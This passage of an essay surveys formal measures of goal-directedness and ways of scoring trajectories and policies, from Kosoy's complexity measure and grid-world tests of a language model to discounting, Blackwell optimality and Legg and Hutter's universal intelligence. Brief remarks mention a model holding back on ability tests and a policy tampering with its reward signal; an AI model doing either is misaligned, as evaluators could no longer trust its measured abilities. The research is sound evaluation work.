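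Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, calling the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also consider a very general prior that includes every computable device and favours those with short programs. Some of these programs imitate agents, so the advantage of an agent explanation can never exceed the length of the imitator's description. One remedy is to penalise devices for long computations as well as long programs.

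### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from the worry that an evaluator can always invent a goal to fit. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by restricting what the goal may refer to. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, instead charges for the length of the goal's description. Her measure is

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\right)$$

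where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. $U$ is a goal, and $M$ fixes a set of beliefs about which environments are likely. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ by the standards of $U$ and $M$. The first term is therefore the shortest program that could match the policy's performance, and the second is the cost of stating the goal and the beliefs.

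Suppose no program shorter than 10,000 bits does as well as a certain policy at some goal, and stating the goal and beliefs takes 300 bits. The policy then scores at least 9,700. If someone instead credits it with the goal of acting exactly as it does, stating that goal means spelling out the whole policy. That takes about as many bits as the shortest program that does as well, so the score is around zero. Kosoy suggests reading $g$ as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. $g$ can't exceed the length of that description by more than a constant, and changing the programming language also shifts it by at most a constant.

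The measure has a problem with short programs that run for a very long time. Suppose the environment is known to be a game of Go against an opponent whose play is also known. A short program can state the rules and search every line of play to the end, and no policy can beat its results. Even a brilliant Go player then couldn't score much above zero for the goal of winning. The argument isn't exact for the full definition, where the beliefs cover every computable environment and no program can find the ideal policy, but short programs with extremely long running times may still do very well. Kosoy presents the definition as tentative and expects to replace $K$ with a complexity measure suited to realistic agents. If that measure also counted computing time, the exhaustive search would have a very high complexity and a skilled player could score highly again.

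She also asks whether a sufficiently high score would determine the policy's goal. She says there is no canonical answer for a rock. She conjectured that two goals for which the same ideal policy is optimal must agree locally, up to a choice of zero and unit, but has since marked the conjecture as false in that form. It fails because an optimal policy that never takes a certain action remains optimal if we lower the value of everything that would follow from that action.

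### Experiments on language models

A policy may fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the ability to achieve it. This ambiguity makes it hard to apply any of these measures to language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main weaknesses of purely behavioural tests.

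Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure a model's goal-directedness relative to its ability. They estimate the model's abilities in controlled settings, calculate the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compare the model's actual behaviour with that. Suppose a task consists of two independent parts. One model succeeds at each part alone 80% of the time, so it should complete the whole task 64% of the time, and it does. A second model succeeds at each part alone 95% of the time, so it should complete the whole task about 90% of the time, but it does so only 70% of the time. The second model performs better but makes less use of its abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of the results, goal-directedness in this sense was measurably distinct from performance in language models and generalised across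 tasks.

This answers the objection about ability only to the extent that the ability tests are sound. If a model also held back on the separate parts, it would appear less able than it is, and its poor result on the whole task would look like the best it could do.

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, which had to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. They varied the grid's width from 7 to 15 squares and the density of walls from open floor to a maze, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell steadily as the grids became larger or had more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

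The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate in that grid was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance with about a hundred pairs of runs.

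An evaluator who considered only the goal "reach the square" would have counted the detours as noise. Adding "collect keys" as a candidate goal would improve the predictions. We can't tell from these runs whether collecting keys is itself a goal for the model, or whether the model has merely learned that keys in grid puzzles are usually worth having.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations. From these they recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help with the problem of ability, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the model's map. The activations held more information about the layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in text, and more about the next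 move afterwards.

### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has on its own.

One can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour observed so far may fit both versions. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows that if a decision affects next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, a policy scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. An evaluator therefore needn't watch for long to find evidence of goals, but can't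 tell from a high score whether a goal is final or a step towards another.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to treating the policy as the only decision-maker. They imagine two mice that can each see what the other decides. Neither mouse's best move is defined until the other's is, and the methods for solving such problems take exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious limitation for policies that respond to one another, but if the second mouse follows a fixed rule, the evaluator can treat it as part of the environment.

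They are equally sceptical about inferring a goal from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and gave the raw weights to another classifier, which identified the task a network had learned no better than chance. They think this suggests that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, but acknowledge that the classifier may have been at fault. Arghal and colleagues had more success, but they read the activations of a single model during a task, which is easier than recognising a goal in the weights of many different networks.

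Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper argument is about Dennett's intentional stance. If a goal is only an assumption that helps predict behaviour, then several incompatible assumptions may be equally useful, and no measurement can find the true one. They think researchers who adopt the stance and then claim to have measured goals are bringing back the inner essence it was meant to do without. They say that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will of course find it.

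Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score here is independent of the evaluator's choices. The probability that Steady was an agent was 50%, 65% or 95%, depending on the rival hypotheses and on how long we watched. But a result that depends on a stated comparison can still be a fact. Once the evaluator has named the candidate goal, the decisions, the environment and the model of mistakes, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. The mouse that always turns left scores zero for cheese as a goal, even if the evaluator wants to find a cheese-seeker. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may have practical value, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

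Stating the candidate goals also makes the problem of fineness more manageable. "Wants this piece of cheese" and "wants any cheese" predict the same behaviour in the original corridor, but different behaviour if the experimenter removes the piece and puts another one at the opposite end. The evaluator should not claim to distinguish the two goals until someone has run that test. This method also can't give a score for goal-directedness in general, because a low score for every listed goal leaves open that the policy is pursuing an unlisted one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their measure as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

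## Which moments of a trajectory should count

An evaluator who chooses a goal, instead of inferring one from behaviour, still has to decide which moments of a trajectory the score should reflect. Late spends three steps in C before it reaches A for good, while Early spends three steps in A before it falls into D. The table shows the results of applying seven common rules to Late and Early. The first five rows cover the first four steps, and the last two cover the endless trajectory. For rules that use state values, A, B, C and D are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0.

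| Rule | Needs | Steady | Late | Early | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at step 4 | ordering | B | A | D | Late |
| Worst state | ordering | B | C | D | Steady |
| Best state | ordering | B | A | A | Early and Late, tied |
| Median state | ordering | B | C | A | Early |
| Total | numbers | 8 | 6 | 9 | Early |
| Discounted total × (1 − γ) | numbers | 2 | 1 + 2γ³ | 3 − 3γ³ | depends on γ |
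| Long-run average | numbers | 2 | 3 | 0 | Late |

The table leaves out Gambler because Gambler never changes state. Every ordering rule gives it an even chance of A or D, and every other rule gives it an average of 1.5 per step, less than Steady's 2. All seven rules evaluate each state separately and then combine the results, so goals about the order of events generally need a score for the whole trajectory.

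### Rules that pick out one state

The simplest rule is to count only one agreed step. It suits a task with a deadline, such as having the floor clean when the guests arrive. But Early wins at step 3 and Late wins at step 4, and the ordering doesn't determine which step to use. Mateusz Bagiński makes this complaint in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, the 2024 post that contains his objection to orderings, and calls the time of measurement a free parameter.

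If the trajectory never ends, an evaluator could wait for it to settle, but Bagiński points out that the test for settling is another free parameter. If three identical states in a row count as settled, Late settles in C and Early in A. If the test requires four, Late settles in A and Early in D.

Scoring the worst state favours stability, and Steady wins because it never drops below B. This makes sense if one bad moment does irreparable harm, as with the temperature of a reactor. Bagiński finds it unsatisfying as a general rule, because the best policy is then whichever lets the state degrade least. It also fails if every policy starts in D and the evaluator includes the starting state, since they all get the same score.

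Scoring a trajectory by its best state suits the high jump, where only the highest clearance counts. It is a poor measure of most other things, since Early gets the top score despite ending in D forever. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows that a learner can optimise the maximum directly, because a maximum, like a sum, can be updated one reward at a time. The paper also considers a discounted maximum, which shrinks later rewards before comparing them. This breaks the tie in favour of Early, which reaches A sooner, but it requires numerical rewards.

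To find the median, the evaluator sorts the steps from worst to best and takes the middle state. Early wins on this rule over four steps, but over seven or more its median is D and Late's is A. The evaluator could also use another quantile, such as the state that a policy matches or exceeds 90% of the time. Bagiński notes that high quantiles select for policies that try to hit a peak, while low ones select for policies that hold on to what they achieve. The choice of quantile therefore depends on how much the evaluator values reaching a peak and how much it values keeping earlier gains.

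Bagiński also considers requiring that the state never get worse. Early fails this test. Steady, Late and Gambler all pass, even when Gambler is stuck in D, and the test doesn't rank them. It would also exclude a policy that briefly lets the state get worse in order to improve it later.

### When an ordering is enough for a total

An ordering of states can sometimes rank totals without any state values. If one trajectory spends at least as many steps as another in A, at least as many in B or better, and at least as many in C or better, over the same number of steps, then its total is at least as high for any state values that respect the ordering. This is the same dominance test that can sometimes rank gambles, with shares of time in place of probabilities.

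Over four steps, none of Steady, Late and Early dominates another. For example, Early spends more steps in A than Steady does (3 against 0) but fewer in B or better (3 against 4). In the long run, Late spends almost all its time in A and dominates the others, so it has the highest long-run average whatever the exact scores of the states. Bagiński credits Altair with suggesting that researchers look for conditions under which an ordering of states gives a nearly complete ordering of trajectories. Dominance gives a partial ordering and works best when policies settle into a single state.

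### Do later states screen off earlier ones?

Altair would not combine states over time. In a comment that Bagiński quotes, he says that the goodness of later states "totally screens off" the goodness of earlier ones, meaning that once we know how good the later state is, the earlier ones make no further difference. Late's three steps in C don't count against it once it has reached A. This fits his rocket example, where all that matters is whether the samples end up on Earth.

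The obvious objection is that people care about the past. Altair answers that if an agent values knowing or remembering that something happened, the memory is part of its mind, and an ordering of total states can take that into account. He concedes that Bagiński cannot use this answer as easily, because Bagiński separates the agent from the environment and ranks only the environment's states. Altair's own formalisation of policies has the same difficulty, since it also keeps the policy's memory outside the environment.

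Scoring only the final state is incomplete even when the ordering covers everything. A tenant cares whether the flat was warm in January, but by June it may be impossible to tell from the flat or the tenant's memory how warm it was on a given night. The evaluator could add a temperature log to the state and rank the logs, but that amounts to ranking trajectories.

Endless trajectories cause a further problem because every state has a later one that screens it off. The evaluator can score Late by the state it settles in. But a policy that alternates between A and D forever never settles, so under this argument the evaluator has no reason to score it at one step rather than the next.

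The argument therefore works well for tasks that produce something and then end. Bagiński's free parameter isn't much of a problem for these tasks either, because the task determines when to measure. His complaint is stronger against a general definition of optimisation, which is supposed to apply where nobody has set a deadline.

### Totals, horizons and discount factors

A total counts every step up to a horizon, the last step the evaluator includes. With the usual values, Early has the highest total for horizons of up to four steps and Steady for a horizon of five. Steady and Late tie at six, and Late has the highest total from seven onwards.

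A discounted total, the kind that temporal γ-indifference leads to, has no last step. Its weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on. Multiplying the result by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1, which turns the total into a weighted average without changing the ranking. The first three steps then have a combined weight of

$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)=1-\gamma^3$$

and all the later steps together have the remaining γ³. The three scores follow directly:

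$$\text{Steady}=2,\qquad \text{Late}=1(1-\gamma^3)+3\gamma^3=1+2\gamma^3,\qquad \text{Early}=3(1-\gamma^3)$$

Early beats Steady when γ³ is below 1/3, or γ below about 0.693. Late beats Steady when γ³ is above 1/2, or γ above about 0.794. Steady wins between these two values. Early and Late tie when γ is about 0.737, where both score only 1.8.

These thresholds depend on the state values. If A is worth 2.1 instead of 3, Steady wins for every γ between about 0.36 and 0.97. So an evaluator can't judge whether a discount factor is reasonable without looking at the state values.

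Discounting still requires choosing a horizon, although a less abrupt one. A common rule of thumb is that a discount factor of γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the two thresholds correspond to 3.3 and 4.9 steps.

Sometimes the task determines the discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give two main cases. In one, a reward is worth less if it comes later, as with money that could have earned interest. In the other, something outside the policy's control, such as an engine failure, may end the run at any step. If the chance of this is 1 − γ after every step, the expected plain total equals the discounted total. So Early is best if the run has more than about a 31% chance of ending after each step, and Late is best if the chance is below about 21%. The equivalence requires the chance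 to be the same in every state and after every action, so an engine that fails more often when the policy drives it hard needs a different calculation.

Another argument for discounting is that it encourages speed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, without discounting, an agent that earns a reward for reaching a goal has no reason to get there quickly. This is true if the agent earns the reward only once. If it earns value for every step it spends at the goal, an undiscounted total up to a fixed horizon already favours arriving early.

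### Discounting in tasks that never end

The main dispute is about continuing tasks, which have no natural end and no built-in discount factor. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff et al., 2019) gives the examples of routing internet traffic and controlling the temperature of a data centre. It notes that one reason for discounting in such tasks is to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, but argues that the practice is conceptually flawed.

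Their title refers to the usual textbook definition of the best policy, which is a policy with the highest discounted total from every possible starting state. Such a policy exists if the learner can represent every policy. In large problems it can't, because it describes its policy with a limited number of adjustable parameters. Among the policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from others, so there may be no best one.

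An evaluator can get a single number by scoring each policy from a fixed starting state, as in the example with Steady, Late and Early. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the beginning of a very long run, whose starting state may never come up again. They would rather weight the states by how often the policy visits them in the long run. The discount factor γ then no longer affects the score. If we draw the starting state from these long-run frequencies, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward is the same at each step and any weighted average over time equals it. Each policy therefore scores its long-run average reward, which is 3 for Late because it spends its long run in A, 2 for Steady and 0 for Early.

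They also give an example in which the discount factor changes the policy's behaviour. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a delayed reward of 2. Suppose that both routes take equally long to return to the start and that the larger reward comes five steps later than the smaller one. Going right earns the higher average reward, but a learner with discount factor γ will go right only if 2γ⁵ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.87.

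Later papers mostly agree about the measure but often keep discounting as a tool. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores its agents by average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, which researchers understand better. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes discounting as a crutch for people who want good long-term averages. In its motivating example, a standard discounted algorithm solves the task only after careful tuning of γ.

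There are good technical reasons to discount future rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that when the discount factor γ is below 1, each round of a standard calculation brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so the estimates converge. Discounting also reduces noise in some learning methods. In one of their grid tasks, discount factors below about 0.83 led to worse policies, while higher ones slowed learning. They add that researchers usually report undiscounted returns even when they train with discounting.

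These reasons for discounting apply to a learner, but not to an evaluator who only has to score finished trajectories. I think Naik and colleagues are right that such an evaluator shouldn't discount a continuing task merely to keep the sum finite. Their case is weaker if people care more about the near future, or if the run might end at any time.

### What the long-run average ignores

The long-run average is the limit of the average value per step as the number of steps grows. Its weakness is that no finite stretch of time affects it, so Early could spend its first million steps in A and still score 0.

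Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, calls this the standard criticism. In his example, one choice yields rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on forever, and the other yields a reward of $c$ followed by the same sequence. Both average 1 however large $c$ is, so a policy that turns down $c$ is still optimal by the average.

The problem is especially serious for tasks that end. Researchers often model the end of a task as a state that yields no reward and that the policy can't leave. Every policy then has an average reward of zero, as Dewanto and Gallagher note. They suggest sending the policy back to the start whenever it finishes, so that the average covers many repetitions of the task.

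The same weakness affects limits on harm. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) considers the average more suitable than a discounted total for systems that run for a long time. He develops a method for maximising average reward while keeping average costs within set limits. But a limit on the long-run average allows any finite number of accidents at the beginning, provided they become rare enough later, so controlling harm in the first year requires a separate limit.

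One fix is to compare policies by their long-run average reward first and break ties with what the average leaves out. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a standard tie-breaker called the bias, which adds up the differences between each reward and the long-run average. Late averages 3 but gets 2 less than that in each of its first three steps, so its bias is −6. A policy that stays in A from the start also averages 3 but has a bias of 0, so it ranks higher.

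Ties can remain even then. Suppose one policy spends one step in B and then stays in D, while another spends one step in D, then one in B, and then stays in D. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 2. The next in a series of further tie-breakers favours the policy that reaches B sooner.

### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proposed in 1962 that a policy should count as optimal if it has the highest discounted total for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. An evaluator who accepts this doesn't have to choose a particular γ. Among our four policies, Late wins because it has the highest total for every γ above 0.794. This test is stricter than comparing long-run averages. A policy that stayed in A from the start would have the same average as Late but would beat it at every discount factor.

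Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The difference between two policies' discounted totals is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Only finitely many policies choose their action from the current state alone and without randomness, so the ranking of these policies stops changing once γ is large enough.

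Finding that last value is difficult. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions whose discounted totals are

$$1,\qquad 6\gamma-8\gamma^2,\qquad \tfrac{8}{3}\gamma-\tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$$

The first action is best for γ below 1/4 and the second for γ between 1/4 and 1/2. The first is best again above 1/2, except at exactly 3/4, where the third ties with it. The best action can provably change any number of times as γ increases, at any chosen values of γ. So an evaluator who finds the same action best at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 can't be sure that it will be best at 0.999.

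They also derive a value of γ that is always high enough, but it is extremely close to 1. For a deterministic environment with four states and whole-number rewards of at most 3, their formula requires γ to be within about 3 × 10⁻³² of 1. The true threshold may be far lower, and they expect tighter bounds are possible. Naik and colleagues add that in practice the threshold depends on facts about the environment that the learner doesn't know, and that most discounted algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

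### Overtaking

Another way to avoid discounting is to compare running totals, as Bowling and colleagues do. One policy overtakes another if its total is ahead from some step onwards, as Late's is ahead of Steady's from step 7. Unlike the long-run average, this comparison can be affected by what happens in a finite number of steps, since a policy that stays in A from the start is always 6 points ahead of Late after the third step.

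The overtaking criterion can also work without state values. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) applies it to the probability of having reached a target state by a given time. Suppose two policies try to move the world from B to A, one succeeding with probability 0.5 at each step and the other with probability 0.1. The probability of eventually reaching A is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. But the first policy is more likely to have reached A by any given step, so it overtakes the second.

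The drawback is that the lead may never settle, as with the repeating cycles of A and D described earlier. This also happens in Jonsson's example if $c$ is 1. With our state values, one policy then alternates B, D, B, D forever, and the other spends one step in C before starting the same cycle. The first is ahead by 1 point after every odd step and behind by 1 after every even step, so neither overtakes the other. Under average overtaking, a variant of the rule that averages these leads, the policies tie because the average is 0. Under Blackwell's test, the first policy is better because its discounted total is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1.

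Jonsson's work helps explain why none of these rules is entirely satisfactory. An evaluator might want an improvement at any single moment to make a trajectory better, and might also want swapping two moments to leave its value unchanged. The second condition matters especially when the moments represent generations of people. Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that meets both conditions and compares every pair of infinite reward sequences, even if each reward is either 0 or 1. Discounting treats moments unequally, the long-run average is unaffected by a change at a single moment, and overtaking leaves some pairs unranked.

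Average overtaking comes closest to meeting all these demands. Jonsson proves that, with finitely many states and actions, it can compare any two reward sequences from policies that choose their actions from the current state alone. It can still fail to rank policies with unlimited memory. For example, if a policy spends 1 step in A, 2 in D, 4 in A, 8 in D and so on, its average value per step swings between about 1 and 2 forever. Gambler's expected average is 1.5, so which policy is ahead keeps changing over time, and it also keeps changing as γ approaches 1.

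## How to weigh environments, and what to compare a score with

A policy that does well in one environment may do badly in another. After scoring the trajectories and averaging over chance, the evaluator has one score per environment for each policy and must combine them. Suppose four policies face two environments, in which the highest attainable scores are 1 and 0.7.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
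|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Leaning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

For any two of the four policies, one scores higher in the first environment and the other in the second, so the evaluator needs a rule for ranking them. Ranking policies by their worst score puts Generalist first. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best attainable score in the same environment. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret puts Leaning first, because it is never more than 0.2 short.

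The third rule is the expected score, which requires a probability $p$ for environment 1. Specialist then scores $p$, Leaning $0.5+0.3p$, Generalist 0.6 and Opposite $0.7-0.7p$.

| Probability of environment 1 | Highest expected score |
|---|---|
| below 1/7 | Opposite |
| 1/7 to 1/3 | Generalist |
| 1/3 to 5/7 | Leaning |
| above 5/7 | Specialist |

Each policy wins for some range of $p$. An evaluator with only a rough idea of $p$ may still get a clear answer, since Leaning wins whenever $p$ is between 1/3 and 5/7, a range that includes even odds.

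The other two rules don't need $p$, but they have their own peculiarities. If we add an environment in which every policy scores 0, all four policies tie on worst score, even though the new environment doesn't distinguish between them. Regret is unaffected, because no policy could have done better there. The worst score also depends on where each environment's scale starts. If we subtract 0.5 from every score in environment 1, Generalist's worst score drops to 0.1, and Leaning now has the highest worst score, 0.3. The ranking by regret or by expected score doesn't change, because the subtraction affects all the policies equally.

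Regret can depend on policies that nobody intends to use. Suppose someone discovers a policy that scores 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. The best attainable score in environment 2 is now 1, so Leaning's largest regret rises to 0.5 while Generalist's stays at 0.4. Generalist now beats Leaning, although neither policy's scores have changed.

Both rules also depend on what counts as a separate environment. An evaluator could describe the two environments as one environment that begins with a fair coin toss. Leaning would then score 0.65 and Generalist 0.6, so Leaning would have the better worst score. The expected score at even odds is the same under either description.

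### When the class contains everything

Altair asked for a diverse environment class. The most diverse class that a computer could simulate contains every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) describe some of these environments in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. One always gives a reward of 0, so every policy's worst score is 0. For any policy that doesn't act at random, another gives 0 forever if the policy takes its usual first action and 1 forever if it takes any other, so the policy's largest regret is 1. These policies therefore tie under both the worst-score rule and the largest-regret rule.

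It doesn't help either to look for a policy that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no such policy exists in this class. If one policy does better in some environment, there is another environment that leads both to a point where their actions differ, then rewards the other policy forever and gives the first nothing.

An expected score can still separate the policies, because the evaluator can give these hostile environments little weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this approach and proposed a single score for any policy whatsoever:

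$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The limit on rewards keeps this total finite without a discount factor. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of complexity that Kosoy uses for goals. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

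The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward policies for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A policy in an unfamiliar environment constantly makes such guesses, and under these weights the simpler guess does better on average.

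Noticing a pattern doesn't always help. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Such luck adds little to a player's score, because the formula gives less weight to games that take longer programs to describe, and a game with a special exception in round 13 takes a longer program than the same game without one.

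An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment that gives every policy the maximum reward is very easy, but it still gets a low weight.

### Which policies score highly

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because many simple environments contain some regularity it can exploit. It fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it ignores its own last action. A version that remembers two steps solves this. In another environment, which has a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward at once, while climbing gives none until the next step, when the ride down gives a much larger one. A policy has to plan two steps ahead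 to find that climbing is worthwhile.

AIXI, an idealised policy, gets the highest score. It starts with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its beliefs, updates them on what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating $\Upsilon$ by generating random programs and testing a policy in the environments those programs describe, though Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test is not straightforward.

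The formula ignores how much computing a policy needs. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that an agent designed to maximise it would compute forever and never act. They contrast the formula with Russell's bounded optimality, which also averages over environments but considers only policies that a given machine can run. If a policy hasn't finished deciding when its time is up, the machine takes a default action. Legg and Hutter argue that efficiency matters but isn't part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain.

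Their formula also scores a reward that the policy receives as part of its observations, which is risky if the policy can tamper with the signal. They concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment. An evaluator could do this by replacing the reward with values assigned to states, provided that the total of those values stayed within fixed limits.

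The preference for simple environments is harder to adjust. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but a policy's score depends almost entirely on how it performs in the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An evaluator who knows where a policy will be used can weight environments by how often each will come up, which is better than weighting them by program length.

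Without some preference of this kind, though, all policies might score the same. The "No Free Lunch" theorem holds that all search methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem, and one critic concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply, because their distribution isn't uniform. This is a good answer, but it means the ranking of policies depends on the choice of weights.

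### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. One universal machine can imitate another using a translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. A few dozen bits hardly matter when the complexity is in the millions, but they greatly affect an average in which short programs carry most of the weight.

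In the table of four policies, a five-bit change in relative program length is enough to move a policy from one end of the ranking to the other. If the shortest program for environment 1 is three bits longer than the one for environment 2, the odds of environment 1 to environment 2 are 1 to 8 and Opposite ranks first. If it is two bits shorter, the odds are 4 to 1 and Specialist ranks first.

Leike and Hutter show that the ranking can be made almost arbitrary. For example, suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's usual first action and reward 1 forever after any other. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. With those weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

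They also prove that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Such a machine gives most weight to an environment that behaves normally while the policy's actions continue, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from them. On a suitable machine, doing nothing is therefore almost the most intelligent policy. If AIXI starts with such beliefs, it will follow the prescribed policy unless the reward it expects from doing so becomes very low. It never learns that departing from the policy would not end its rewards, because it would have to depart to find out.

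Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable policies if the machines were simple, and they found that natural choices of machine did not much affect the order of their simple examples. Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict this, because Leike and Hutter agree that the machines they used are unnatural. But "natural" still has no definition. One attempt to define it relied on a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily each one imitates the others, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard.

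Requiring short translators might not exclude rigged machines anyway. A program that imitates a rigged machine on an ordinary one needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and a threshold. If the favoured policy is "do nothing", that description can be short.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't help, because the evaluator still has to choose the weights. The result is also one more candidate of the same kind, since Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted mixture of the distributions from all universal machines is itself the distribution from some universal machine. The theorem is about predicting sequences, not acting, but Leike and Hutter build their examples from a similar fact about mixtures of environments.

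Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the choice of universal machine could be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess ability, for example, can choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. They also propose allowing rewards from −1 to 1 and narrowing the choice to machines on which every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, in which all rewards change sign. Any universal machine can be modified to meet this condition by making each program begin with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed. A policy that ignores rewards then scores exactly 0, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image.

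*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives some further support for treating symmetry as desirable, but it too describes such properties as elusive. Symmetry also allows plenty of rigging. Suppose the reward at the first step is slightly positive in one environment and slightly negative in its mirror image, and the policy's next action determines everything else. A symmetric machine can give this pair nearly all the weight. Policies that respond to the first reward in one way then score well and those that respond in the opposite way score badly, although neither response is more sensible in general.

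Choosing a machine to suit the purpose is reasonable, but it gives up part of Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria. The measure is then an expected score whose weights the evaluator has chosen indirectly, by choosing the machine.

### Weights that a policy could anticipate

Altair would also weigh an infinite class of environments by something like description length, and suggests that a finite class could have equal weights. He adds that the distribution should be one that an agent could reasonably anticipate, and that an incomputable one seems somewhat unfair. Taken literally, this excludes Legg and Hutter's weights, since no program can compute them.

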